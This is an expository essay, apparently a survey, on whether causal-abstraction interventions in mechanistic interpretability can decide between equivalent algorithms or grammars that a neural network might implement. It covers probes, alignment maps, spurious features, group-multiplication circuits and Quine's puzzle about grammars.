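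The first danger is real, though some of the usual examples don't clearly show it. Researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models, but a linear map could still swap one day for another, because a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can assign two coordinates to one variable. A better example is a 2024 study by Róbert Csordás and colleagues, who found that recurrent networks, an older design, stored sequences in a fundamentally non-linear way. Experimenters can't easily use causal abstraction to find out how common such cases are, because they have to assume an answer when they choose the map.

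Linear maps can also mislead, even apart from the networks that match several algorithms under a rotation. *Parasite Features* describes a language model that writes "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose that one unit stores −0.5 for a singular subject and 0.5 for a plural one, and that an added unit, connected to nothing, holds −1 after a masculine noun and 1 after a feminine one. On "The man next to the counter" the gender and number units hold −1 and −0.5, and on "The woman next to the counter" they hold 1 and −0.5. If the map uses the direction halfway between the two units, swapping the woman's value into the man's sentence changes the units to 0 and 0.5, and the model writes "are". The swap makes it look as if gender controlled the verb, although the added unit has no effect. A run without a swap would refute the rule that gender controls the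 verb, because the model writes "is" after the woman's sentence too. But the paper reports that alignment search found similar false features in real language models, in agreement and in two-digit addition, with linear maps only slightly freer than rotations.

### The dispute about probes

Researchers had faced a similar dilemma with probes. A simple probe may miss information that a representation contains, and a complex one may learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same probe on a control task, in which every word has a random label. They reasoned that a probe could solve the control task only by memorising, so a good probe should do well on the real task and badly on the control. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity. In their experiments, probes on one layer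 of the language model ELMo predicted parts of speech about as accurately as probes on a random representation, but with much higher selectivity.

Other papers criticised control tasks, which test probes on random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Tiago Pimentel, later one of the four researchers behind the theorem, and colleagues, accepted the need for controls but argued that random labels make an unnatural task. The best probe for it memorises the labels and guesses the most common one for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which made it look the least selective, although other tests indicated the opposite. Its score fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so performance on a control task depends on the model's activations as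 well as on the probe.

Pimentel and other colleagues suggested in *Pareto Probing* (2020) that researchers should report accuracy and complexity together, since anyone can game a method that uses only one. But this doesn't determine which trade-off between the two is right. According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), some researchers advocated simple probes, while others measured complexity in various ways or avoided training a probe at all. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled.

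Interventions were supposed to rule out information that the network ignores, because a swap has an effect only if the rest of the network responds to what has changed. The theorem shows that this safeguard fails when the map is flexible enough. Such a map can convert information that the network ignores into a state that the network responds to, so the swap succeeds anyway.

*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* raises the same difficulty, describing alignment maps as "almost unconstrained", and proposes using linguistic theory to decide which hypotheses are worth testing. That would exclude many absurd algorithms, such as the counterparts of difference-first addition. But it would not help with Quine's example, because linguistic theory can justify grouping either AB with C or A with BC. A theory that excluded one of these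 would have answered the question before the experiment began.

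## Proposals for narrowing the choice of algorithm, 2025 and 2026

Linguistic theory can limit which algorithms and maps an experimenter may use, but researchers have also proposed limits that don't depend on the subject matter. Two cases from the hand-built network that adds three numbers show how much each limit achieves. Difference-first addition passes the swap test only with a map built to make it pass, so a good limit should exclude it. Left-first and right-first addition both pass with plain rotations, so a limit that answered Quine would have to rule out one of them.

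### Shorter descriptions

The most familiar proposal is to prefer the simplest explanation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) bases this on the principle of minimum description length, which statisticians use to choose between models of noisy data:

```
total cost = bits needed to write down the model
           + bits needed to write down the data, given the model
```

A trained network differs from noisy data because its weights already describe it exactly. The paper therefore recommends the least complex explanation that is faithful to the network within a limit the user sets. It adds that an explanation faithful only to the network's outputs would give no insight into the mechanism.

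If the map counts as part of the explanation, this principle excludes difference-first addition, whose map needs a separate choice of state for each of 999,000 pairs of inputs. The map for left-first addition needs only the direction (1, 1, 0), but the map for right-first addition is just as short, since it needs only the direction (0, 1, 1). By simplicity alone, the best explanation would be that the network adds all three numbers in one step, since this has no intermediate variable to locate. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model, because it is perfectly faithful and leaves the network a black box.

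A better measure of simplicity might not narrow the choice of algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two minimal explanations. A symmetry of the model turns each explanation into the other, so no preference that respects the symmetry can favor one over the other. The three-number network has the same kind of symmetry. Swapping its first and third units leaves the network unchanged, because the output unit treats them alike, but it turns left-first addition into right-first addition.

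Trained networks may be less symmetrical. When GPT-2 small processes the second number, it has access to the first but not the third. Pîslar and colleagues think this is why left-first addition had a higher IIA than the other two orders in the middle layers of their network, although none of the three fitted those layers perfectly.

### Every part of the network

One could require an explanation to cover every part of the network. Neither of the two algorithms that passed on one XOR network would then be enough by itself, because each leaves out a distinction that the other needs. An explanation of the whole first hidden layer would have to include both pairs of checks, or something equivalent to them.

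The requirement does not distinguish between the two orders of addition. Someone who favours left-first can account for the whole layer by treating x1 + x2 as the intermediate sum, x3 as the third number, and x1 − x2 as having no effect on the output. Someone who favours right-first can do the same with x2 + x3, x1 and x2 − x3.

### Several variables at once

Experimenters often test an algorithm's variables one at a time. Suppose someone has found both sums in the three-number layer and concludes that the network computes both. The proposed algorithm computes S = X + Y and T = Y + Z, and then gives S + T − Y as the output. With 8, 3, 2 as the base and 1, 4, 6 as the source, each variable passes by itself, but the two fail together:

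| Swap | Layer afterwards | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| S only | 5, 0, 2 | 7 | 7 |
| T only | 8, 5.5, 4.5 | 18 | 18 |
| S, then T | 5, 4, 6 | 15 | 12 |
| T, then S | 3.75, 1.25, 4.5 | 9.5 | 12 |

The order of the swaps matters because the directions for S and T overlap. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, exclude such cases by requiring that interventions on two different variables give the same result in either order.

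Testing variables jointly therefore stops an experimenter from combining separate successes into one explanation. But the combined algorithm still passes if the map may use slanted axes. Left-first addition passes a joint test even without them, because the network will add S from one source to the third number from another. Right-first addition passes in the same way.

### More tasks

Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations per operation when they trained a network on several operations, at least up to four. To see how a second task can exclude an explanation, suppose the three-number network gets a second output, the sum of the first two numbers.

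Left-first addition still passes. After its swap the layer holds 5, 0, 2, so the outputs are 7 and 5, and the algorithm predicts both because it uses the same intermediate sum for each. Right-first addition now fails. Its swap should change only the sum of the last two numbers, so the second output should stay at 8 + 3 = 11. But the layer then holds 8, 5.5, 4.5, and the second output is 13.5. No other rotation can change the first output by the right amount without also changing the second.

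This proposal is the first to choose between the two orders, but it does so only if the experimenter restricts the maps to rotations. With the slanted axes x1, x2 and x2 + x3, the right-first swap changes the layer to 8, 3, 7, and the outputs are 18 and 11, as right-first addition requires. So the choice depends on a restriction that nothing in the network justifies.

### New inputs

Sutter and colleagues, whose theorem shows only that a map exists, concluded that generalisation should play a crucial role in causal abstraction because it distinguishes understanding a network from memorising its behaviour. Requiring generalisation convincingly excludes difference-first addition, whose map lists states only for the numbers from 1 to 10 and so has no entry for 11, 3, 2. It does not exclude left-first or right-first addition, because their directions work equally well for 11, negative numbers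 and fractions.

The evidence from language models is better for this proposal than for the others. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables in language models. Knowing where the variables were helped predict how a model would answer unfamiliar versions of a task, such as the price question with Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new question to an algorithm they already used.

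### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

The question of when a physical system carries out an algorithm is older than neural networks. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if this requires only a mapping from physical states to computational ones, any ordinary object implements any simple automaton. For example, a machine might go through the states A, B, A, B in four minutes. In the same four minutes, a rock passes through four physical states, all different because it is always warming, cooling or wearing away. If "A" means the first or third of these states and "B" means the second or fourth, the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

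In 1996 David Chalmers replied that a machine's rules also fix what it would do if it were in another state or received another input, and Putnam's labels don't cover those cases. He also required the machine's state to have several components, each with its own physical part, and required the causal relations between those parts to match the rules.

Interchange interventions test what a network would do if its internal states were changed, so they meet Chalmers's demand for more than a record of what happened. But Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the 2025 theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because it also applies to causal accounts like Chalmers's. One could resist this argument by requiring each variable to have its own units. But then the small network that solves the equality task would not implement the algorithm that checks both pairs, since that algorithm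 was found only after a rotation. The rule also would not guarantee a unique answer, because both XOR algorithms passed the test with variables matched to whole units.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion instead. In their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system after some one-to-one translation of the system's variables. They are inclined to allow any such translation, arguing that even a strange one gives an experimenter complete control over everything the algorithm describes, and that a causal explanation is meant to provide control.

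They test this view on two circuits for the equality task:

```
Circuit 1:  B1 = first pair matches      B2 = second pair matches
            answer = (B1 equals B2)
Circuit 2:  D1 = first pair matches      D2 = the answer to the whole task
            answer = D2
```

Circuit 2 has no variable for whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when D1 equals D2, so a translation turns Circuit 2 into the first circuit. Under this translation, setting B1 by hand means fixing D1 and also rewiring D2 so that it depends only on the second pair. Many people would deny that Circuit 2 carries out the first algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is really about what makes a good explanation.

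They find it hard to see what more one could ask of an explanation of a single system with a fixed list of inputs. But people usually want to know what a system will do with untried inputs or after more training, and tasks rarely have sharp boundaries. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces, and can also tell up from down. If the child uses the first circuit, we should expect success with shapes and arrows too. An algorithm supports such predictions only if the system stores the algorithm's variables in a form native to how the system works, so that new inputs reach the right variable. They explain the appeal of linear maps in the same way. When they wrote, they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly.

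They use the same reasoning to explain how an internal state can misrepresent something. A network that gets one pair of objects wrong perfectly implements an algorithm with that mistake built in. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits less exactly, and we should prefer it because it predicts better.

This is a strong defence of causal abstraction as a tool of explanation, but it concedes a good deal to Putnam. The three-number network implements left-first, right-first and difference-first addition simultaneously, so the question becomes which of them explains it best. Prediction rules out difference-first addition, but left-first and right-first addition make the same predictions for new numbers. Further training might separate those two in a real network, but it probably wouldn't in the hand-built one, which could learn anything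 about its last two numbers as easily as about its first two.

### Swaps that use a dormant pathway

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described a different way for a successful swap to mislead. Take a layer with two units. The first is −1 for some inputs and 1 for others, but has no effect on the output. The second is 0 for every input, but any other value would change the output. The layer is (−1, 0) on the base and (1, 0) on the source. If the experimenter swaps along the direction halfway between the two units, the base's layer becomes (0, 1). The second unit is no longer 0, so the output changes. It looks as if the first unit's information controls the output, although neither unit has any effect in normal runs.

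They concluded that such a swap creates an illusion because it exploits a direction that the rest of the network ignores. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others, who had developed distributed alignment search, replied in 2024 that genuine variables can also lie partly along ignored directions. For example, if a network adds two units that hold 8 and 3, replacing the 8 with 1 changes the layer by (−7, 0). That change is the sum of (−3.5, −3.5), which lowers the output by 7, and (−3.5, 3.5), which leaves it unchanged. Half of the movement is along a direction that the output ignores, yet the swap correctly replaces the first number.

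*Parasite Features* gives a different explanation for misleading swaps and treats the 2023 illusions as a special case. It argues that a swap misleads when the map links two directions that the model processes independently, whether or not the model ignores either of them. One direction separates the inputs into two classes, and the other steers the output. The paper proves that if these directions exist and the classes are far enough apart, some linear map will pass the test by linking the two directions. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

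Its most worrying example is an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. To add 27 and 64, a model might record that 7 + 4 exceeds 9 and carry a one into the tens. If so, replacing this record with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right, but researchers using rotations had failed to find the carry variable in it. Using a slightly less constrained linear map, the paper found one that worked well.

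The researchers then deleted the two dimensions that this map used. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. They also found that they could make the same information about carrying change answers by amounts other than ten. This second result is stronger evidence that the map itself had created the connection, because the deletion did slightly more harm than random deletions and language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

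The paper also offers a test, in which the researchers moved the model's state to many points in the plane the map had found and recorded the output at each. For the false features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary agreement between a verb and its subject, the singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. The test excludes many spurious variables, but it excludes neither left-first nor right-first addition, because in both cases the direction that carries the sum also changes the output.

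### Different algorithms for different inputs

Some researchers have stopped looking for one algorithm that fits every input. Pîslar and colleagues test several candidates on all pairs of inputs. For each candidate, they find the largest set of inputs among which IIA stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest of these sets to its candidate, then repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs. They assign any leftover inputs to the trivial model. The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs that the other models explain.

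In the addition network, each of the three numbers was separately present up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only the total remained. At layer 7, combinations of algorithms explained more inputs than single algorithms when the IIA threshold was 90 per cent, but not when it was 80 per cent. The gain was clearer on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, where single algorithms explained at most half the inputs with perfect IIA, while one combination explained 75 per cent and another 88 per cent.

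Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use an algorithm's failures to improve it. They connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then look for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are connected. Comparing this group with the remaining inputs can show what the algorithm left out.

They tried this on a question close to Quine's. They trained GPT-2 small on a task that two formulas solve equally well:

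```
(p and q) or r
(p or r) and (q or r)
```

The network was 99.7 per cent accurate. They began with a hypothesis with no intermediate steps, only the final answer, and found a place in layer 7 that matched the answer with an IIA of about 0.78. The match held mostly on inputs where "p and q" was false. On those inputs the answer is r, so the place apparently held r. They therefore added "p and q" as a separate variable, located it, and repeated the procedure, which separated p from q. They concluded that the network follows the first formula.

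This is one of the few experiments aimed at choosing between equivalent procedures in a trained network. The evidence for the first formula is good, but finding one algorithm doesn't rule out another, as the XOR networks showed. Ruling out the second formula would also require searching for "p or r" and "q or r" with the same methods and not finding them.

Their other two experiments used existing language models:

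- Gemma 2 read ten short statements, such as one about John filling a cup with beer, and then had to say who had filled the cup. The hypothesis was that it finds the position of the right statement and looks up the name there. Only 24 per cent of input pairs were connected. The hypothesis worked for the first three positions and the last, but not for those in between. A classifier trained on the model's internal features could pick out inputs on which the IIA was 98 per cent.
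- Llama 3.1 had to recall facts about cities, and the hypothesis was that one subspace holds a city's language. The overall IIA was 14.3 per cent. It rose to about 98 per cent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones.

The second result shows a weakness of sorting inputs into groups. Swapping the language of one Spanish-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so a subspace unrelated to language would pass too. A high score within a group is informative only if the variable takes different values in that group.

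### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. The method makes variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task. It then checks whether a network's internal states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The resulting score, called congruity, is 1 if the other network's states are just as similar and 0 if a network's states always resemble those of its own variants more.

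The researchers calibrated the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The method therefore distinguished algorithms that give the same answers, and it gave higher scores to pairs that were more alike.

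They then applied it to the task of completing a sentence with the right name, using 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

The method requires someone to identify the parts that play no role, and Mahale's results suggest that different analysts could identify very different parts. It also can't determine which algorithm a network follows unless that network is compared with one whose algorithm is known. For the addition problem, one could build a left-first network and a right-first network and check which one a trained network resembles. The method would distinguish the two built networks only if their internal states differed by more than a linear transformation, so it too depends on a view about which maps matter.

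### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want any paper that makes a causal claim about a network to list the assumptions under which its evidence supports that claim, test at least one of them, and say how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They take the practice from econometrics, where authors have to say why their data identify a cause. For causal abstraction, one such assumption is that the search finds genuine alignments and not artefacts of the optimisation, and a high IIA doesn't test this assumption.

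They audited ten well-known papers, including the Alpaca study. None had a section on these assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. Five papers used a measure of success in place of the missing assumptions, and three more partly did so. A second audit, of 30 papers with two coders, also found no dedicated sections. Between 19 and 26 of those papers relied on a measure of success in this way, depending on how the coders' disagreements were settled.

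The second audit is weaker than it sounds because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract can't contain a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed only modestly about how much each paper disclosed. The first audit used the papers' main text, but one person did the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately. They acknowledge these limits and don't claim to have measured how common the problem is.

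In another paper titled *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the more specific proposal that researchers should state the quantity they want to know, the interventions they allow, and the equivalence class, meaning the set of hypotheses that those interventions can't tell apart. The paper compares such hypotheses to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. It cites Quine for the related point that a stranger's behaviour can be interpreted in several ways. For the three-number network, researchers would report that swaps with rotations leave at least left-first, right-first and first-and-third addition in the class. This would not rule out any of these algorithms, but it would show readers which question remains open.

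### How networks multiply in a group

In one dispute over rival explanations, researchers re-examined the same kind of network and worked out how the explanations were related. The network's task comes from group theory, where a group is a set of operations that can be performed one after another, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements x and y, the network must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as both together.

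*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, explained such networks using representations, which assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two rearrangements. In this account, the network converts x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and selects the answer whose matrix matches the product.

Later that year Dashiell Stander and colleagues repeated the experiment exactly and came to a different conclusion. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) explains the networks in terms of cosets, which are classes of rearrangements. For example, the 120 rearrangements fall into five classes of 24 according to where they send the first object. On this explanation, units respond to the classes that x and y belong to, and the network combines many of these responses to single out one answer.

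Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both explanations had missed. For rearrangements of five objects, the network can learn five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. The matrix for a rearrangement simply permutes these vectors. A unit that uses the matrix therefore also records where the rearrangement sends an object, which is the information in a coset. Up to scaling, one circuit in the network gives each candidate answer z this score:

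```
score(z) = − Σ [ b · M b′ ] × max(0, a · (b − b′))

M is the matrix for "undo x, then z, then undo y", in the group's notation x⁻¹zy⁻¹.
The sum runs over all pairs b, b′ of the five vectors, and a is a fixed vector.
```

If z is the right answer, M leaves every vector unchanged. The first factor is then large only when b and b′ are the same vector, and then the second factor is zero. For every other pair, b · b′ is negative, so the minus sign makes the pair's contribution to the score positive or zero. If z is wrong, M moves some vectors onto others. As long as the five vectors have different products with a, at least one of them moves to a vector with a larger product with a. That pair has a large first factor and a positive second factor, which lowers the score. The right answer therefore scores highest.

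They tested whether the explanation could help prove that a network is accurate. One can always measure accuracy by running the network on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, but a good explanation should allow a shorter proof. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation, then calculates how far that network scores the right answer above the others and how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

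The program ran three times as fast as checking every pair, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they had trained. The researchers could get no useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, at least for those networks, though a more skilled researcher might have obtained a guarantee from the earlier ones. This work is also the clearest case of requiring an explanation to account for every part of a network, because any omission weakens the guarantee.

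The two explanations turned out to be partial descriptions of one structure, so there was mostly no need to choose between them. Left-first and right-first addition cannot be reconciled this way, because each explanation is already complete by its own standard. A proof that an explanation is accurate also does not show that it is the only one, since a different explanation might support an equally short proof.

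Other researchers have studied what training makes such networks learn. According to Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, Depen Morwani and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for a simple kind of network, the solution that separates right from wrong answers by the widest margin must have the features Chughtai and colleagues observed. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) addresses the same question for every finite group and, according to its title, proves that networks learn representations. Such theorems offer a reason, independent of swaps, to prefer one explanation, because they concern which solutions training can reach.

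## Whether interventions can decide between equivalent grammars

To test Quine's two analyses of ABC on a network, an experimenter has to turn each tree into an algorithm. The natural way is to assume that every constituent has a value, which the system computes from the values of its parts and then uses instead of those values. A grammar doesn't guarantee this, so a failed test might be evidence against the assumption and not the grammar.

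### Two causal models for ABC

Suppose a network has learned to judge whether sentences such as "John likes Harry" are true in a tiny world with these facts:

| | Harry | Mary |
|---|---|---|
| John likes | true | false |
| John fears | false | true |
| Jane likes | true | true |
| Jane fears | true | false |

Here A is the subject, B the verb and C the object. If AB is a constituent, "John likes" has a value, the set of people John likes. If BC is a constituent, "likes Harry" has a value, the set of people who like Harry. The analyses then become two causal models:

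```
AB and C:    P = everyone X for whom "A B X" is true     answer: is C in P?
A and BC:    Q = everyone X for whom "X B C" is true     answer: is A in Q?
```

Both models give the right answer for all eight sentences, but they predict different results for some swaps. Suppose the base is the false sentence "John fears Harry" and the source is the true sentence "Jane likes Mary". Swapping P brings in the set of people Jane likes, which includes Harry, so the answer should change to "true". Swapping Q brings in the set of people who like Mary, which doesn't include John, so the answer should stay "false".

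The test works because the network judges truth. Quine's grammars determine only which strings are sentences. In the language whose sentences are strings of *a*'s, a network that judges only whether a string is a sentence always answers yes, so no swap can change its answer, and the left and right grammars both pass under any map. A similar problem arises in English if the experimenter swaps only between grammatical sentences. Replacing "took the book" with "saw the dog", or "the man took" with "the girl saw", produces another grammatical sentence. The experimenter needs either a richer output, such as truth, meaning or the next word, or some ungrammatical inputs. Quine likewise held that evidence about tacit rules must go beyond judgements of well-formedness.

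### Finding both groupings, or neither

If the swap for P works on every pair of sentences and the swap for Q never does, that is good evidence that AB is the network's constituent. Both swaps might also work, sometimes only because the network has not yet combined any of the words. Every network starts with the three words stored separately, and at that point swapping A and B together has the effect that P requires, and swapping B and C together has the effect that Q requires. The experimenter can check for this by trying to overwrite the verb alone, as with the numbers that a network still stored separately.

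Both groupings might also be real steps in the calculation. A parser, a procedure that finds the tree for a sentence, often fills in a table recording which constituents each stretch of words could form. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) notes that such a table can include stretches that the grammar allows as constituents but that are not part of the final tree. For example, given Geach's sentence about Plato's teacher, a parser of this kind would record "Plato was bald" as a possible sentence before discarding it. According to *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026), several studies suggest that transformers parse in a similar way, handling many stretches of words in parallel. A network could therefore hold values for both AB and BC but use only one of them. A probe would find both values, but swapping a value should change the answer only if the network uses it.

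If neither swap works, the network may store the values in a form the map cannot capture, or in a place the experiment did not test. It may use AB for some sentences and BC for others, so each hypothesis fails on some inputs. Or it may have memorised the eight facts, in which case neither grouping describes how it gets its answers.

### Experiments on syntax in language models

No published experiment seems to have tested which of two extensionally equivalent grammars a language model uses internally. The closest experiments test whether a model uses one mechanism or several to handle different constructions.

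Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, studied how verbs agree with their subjects. In "The key to the cabinets is next to the coins", a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would write "are", so outputs alone can rule out that strategy. The researchers also changed units inside the models. They set one unit at a time to the value it would have had if the subject had been plural instead of singular, or the reverse, and measured how far this pushed the model towards the wrong verb form. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effect kept growing towards the top layers when the verb directly followed its subject. When even one adverb came between them, the effect peaked in the upper-middle layers and then faded. The researchers concluded that these models use two mechanisms. A third model, XLNet, showed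 the same pattern throughout, perhaps because it sees words in many different orders during training.

This result bears on equivalent grammars more closely than the researchers' own comparison does. One grammar might have a single rule, that a verb agrees with its subject. Another might have one rule for subjects next to their verbs and a second for all others. Both grammars generate the same sentences, and the result seems to favour two rules for GPT-2. But the evidence is weak, because a single rule might need different layers when the subject is further away. The findings on XLNet also conflict, since different constructions shared fewer units than one would expect if a single mechanism handled them all.

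Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, directly altered the information that versions of BERT represented about the boundaries of relative clauses, such as "that the lawyers like" in "the friend that the lawyers like". BERT's choice of words changed in the way English grammar requires, and the effect largely carried over from one type of relative clause to another.

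In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) asked a similar question about sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual place. In "I wonder what the lion ate", "what" stands for the thing eaten, and nothing follows "ate". The same happens in "It was the gazelle that the lion ate". Linguists call the displaced phrase a filler and the empty place a gap. A grammar could have one rule for all such constructions or a separate rule for each, and generate the same sentences either way.

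The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the activations of Pythia models that encoded that a gap was coming. They learned the direction from some constructions and tested it on others. If the mechanism is shared, swapping activations along a direction learned from questions should also make the model leave a gap after "It was clear that the man liked", where it would normally write an object such as "the boy". Swaps transferred between seven constructions much better than to two control tasks, one of them subject-verb agreement. Directions learned from frequent constructions tended to work on rarer ones. Transfer was weaker when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, and it was poor between simple sentences and sentences with an embedded clause. The study is good evidence for a partly shared mechanism, but the researchers say their results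 can't settle how systematic a mechanism must be to count as a rule.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) gives independent support for the shared mechanism. Kumon and Yanaka swapped whole components without training a map. In the Pythia model with a billion weights, the same few attention heads, the parts that move information from one word to another, mattered across all seven constructions. They found no such unity for words like "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation or a question ("No student has ever left", but not "The student has ever left"). An older account explains many of these contexts by one property: a claim in them still holds when someone narrows its terms, as "No student ate vegetables" implies "No student ate carrots". The components that mattered in the model varied with the type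 of context, which counts against a single mechanism of that sort. They also found that results from distributed alignment search fluctuated a good deal on sentences with new vocabulary, whereas swaps of whole components gave consistent results. This is a reason to trust the shared mechanism more than the details of any learned direction.

Interventions can also suggest grammars that nobody had proposed. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) studied why people accept "I know what he looked down and saw" but not "I know what he hates art and loves". How strongly each of 25 language models predicted a gap in such sentences correlated with human ratings at between 0.54 and 0.80. In the three models they examined further, the mechanism for ordinary questions was also active in these sentences, but was blocked to varying degrees. They ran unrelated text through the part of the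 model responsible for the blocking, and found that "and" had different representations in the two kinds of sentence. They suggest that speakers may also have two subtly different versions of "and". Someone could presumably write an equivalent grammar with a single "and" and a restriction on verb phrases, and the two grammars would be a good pair for testing Quine's challenge.

Linguists already have another candidate pair in dependency grammar and context-free grammar. A dependency grammar links each word to the word it depends on and has no phrases as such. *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007) lists the usual kind of dependency grammar, in which links never cross, as weakly equivalent to context-free grammar. In "the man took the book", both nouns depend on "took". If a unit is a word together with everything that depends on it, "the man" and "the book"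 are units but "took the book" is not. An experimenter could therefore test whether some state in a network behaves as the value of "took the book". *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) found that activations in four models carried information about constituents even when the sentences made no sense, but probing does not show whether the models used that information.

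*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) extends the work on gaps to seven languages. The researchers first had to decide which positions in a French sentence correspond to which in a German one, and they left out the verb for German and Dutch, where embedded verbs come last. Quine, who was suspicious of linguistic universals, would ask whether a similarity found this way came from the model or from how the sentences were lined up. Swaps give a better answer than translation does, because a wrong match between positions should usually make a swap fail.

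### Recordings from human brains

Surgeons can disrupt speech by stimulating parts of a patient's brain, but nobody can put a listener's brain into the state that another sentence would have produced. Researchers have instead recorded brain activity and compared it with what various parsers would do. In 2017, Matthew Nelson and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients as they read sentences one word at a time. In several language areas, activity rose with each word and fell when the latest words could combine into a phrase. A model that builds phrases fitted this pattern better than models based on how likely one word is to follow another.

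Their finding suggests a test of Quine's example. If "the man took" is a unit, activity should fall at "took", because that word completes it. If "took the book" is the unit, activity should not fall until "book". The test assumes that activity falls when a phrase is complete, and a defender of the losing grammar could reject that assumption or propose a parser that waits before combining words. Anderson's problem with reaction times therefore also arises for brain activity.

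*A Dependency Look at the Reality of Constituency* (2017), a reply to Nelson and colleagues, objects that they did not compare constituents with the most serious alternative, dependencies between words. It adds that pairs of neighbouring words are a weak baseline, since only about half of such pairs are linked by a dependency. The objection is fair, because outperforming a model that has no structure doesn't show which structure is right.

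Later studies have mostly varied the parser and kept the grammar fixed, the reverse of what Quine's question requires. *Diverging neural dynamics for syntactic structure building in naturalistic speaking and listening* used parsers to predict activity in three language regions. Speakers seemed to build phrases mostly before saying each word, while listeners combined words after hearing them. The researchers think both may draw on the same syntactic representations. If so, the timing of brain activity depends on the task as well as the tree, which makes it harder to infer the tree from the timing.

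Other recordings show that the brain responds to structure and not only to sound. The Italian "la porta", for example, can be a noun phrase meaning "the door" or a verb phrase meaning "brings it". *High gamma response tracks different syntactic structures in homophonous phrases* reports that when epilepsy patients heard such strings, activity in many brain areas differed between the two structures. But any reasonable grammar distinguishes nouns from verbs, so the result can't favour one equivalent grammar over another. Recordings can also follow the rhythm of phrases in steady speech, as in *Intracranial mapping of linguistic structure building during listening speech comprehension*. For a series of three-word sentences ABC, the rhythm would be the same whether AB or BC is the phrase, since each sentence has one phrase either way. Only the position of the response within the sentence could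 differ.

### Which rivals matter to Quine

The equivalent descriptions that survive intervention are of several kinds, and not all of them would have troubled Quine.

| Rivals | Example | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Notational variants | T2 and the version with names as functions | Only the code for each value |
| One algorithm in several places | Two units that can each stand for "at least one" | Where the network stores a value |
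| Different intermediate variables | P and Q, or left-first and right-first addition | Which inputs lead to the same value |

Notational variants pass and fail the same swaps, so by Quine's standard they don't really differ. His question about ABC concerns different intermediate variables, P and Q, not where in the brain a rule is. Changing the code for P can't turn it into Q. In the tiny world, "John likes" and "Jane fears" have the same P, since each is true only of Harry, while "likes Mary" and "fears Harry" have the same Q.

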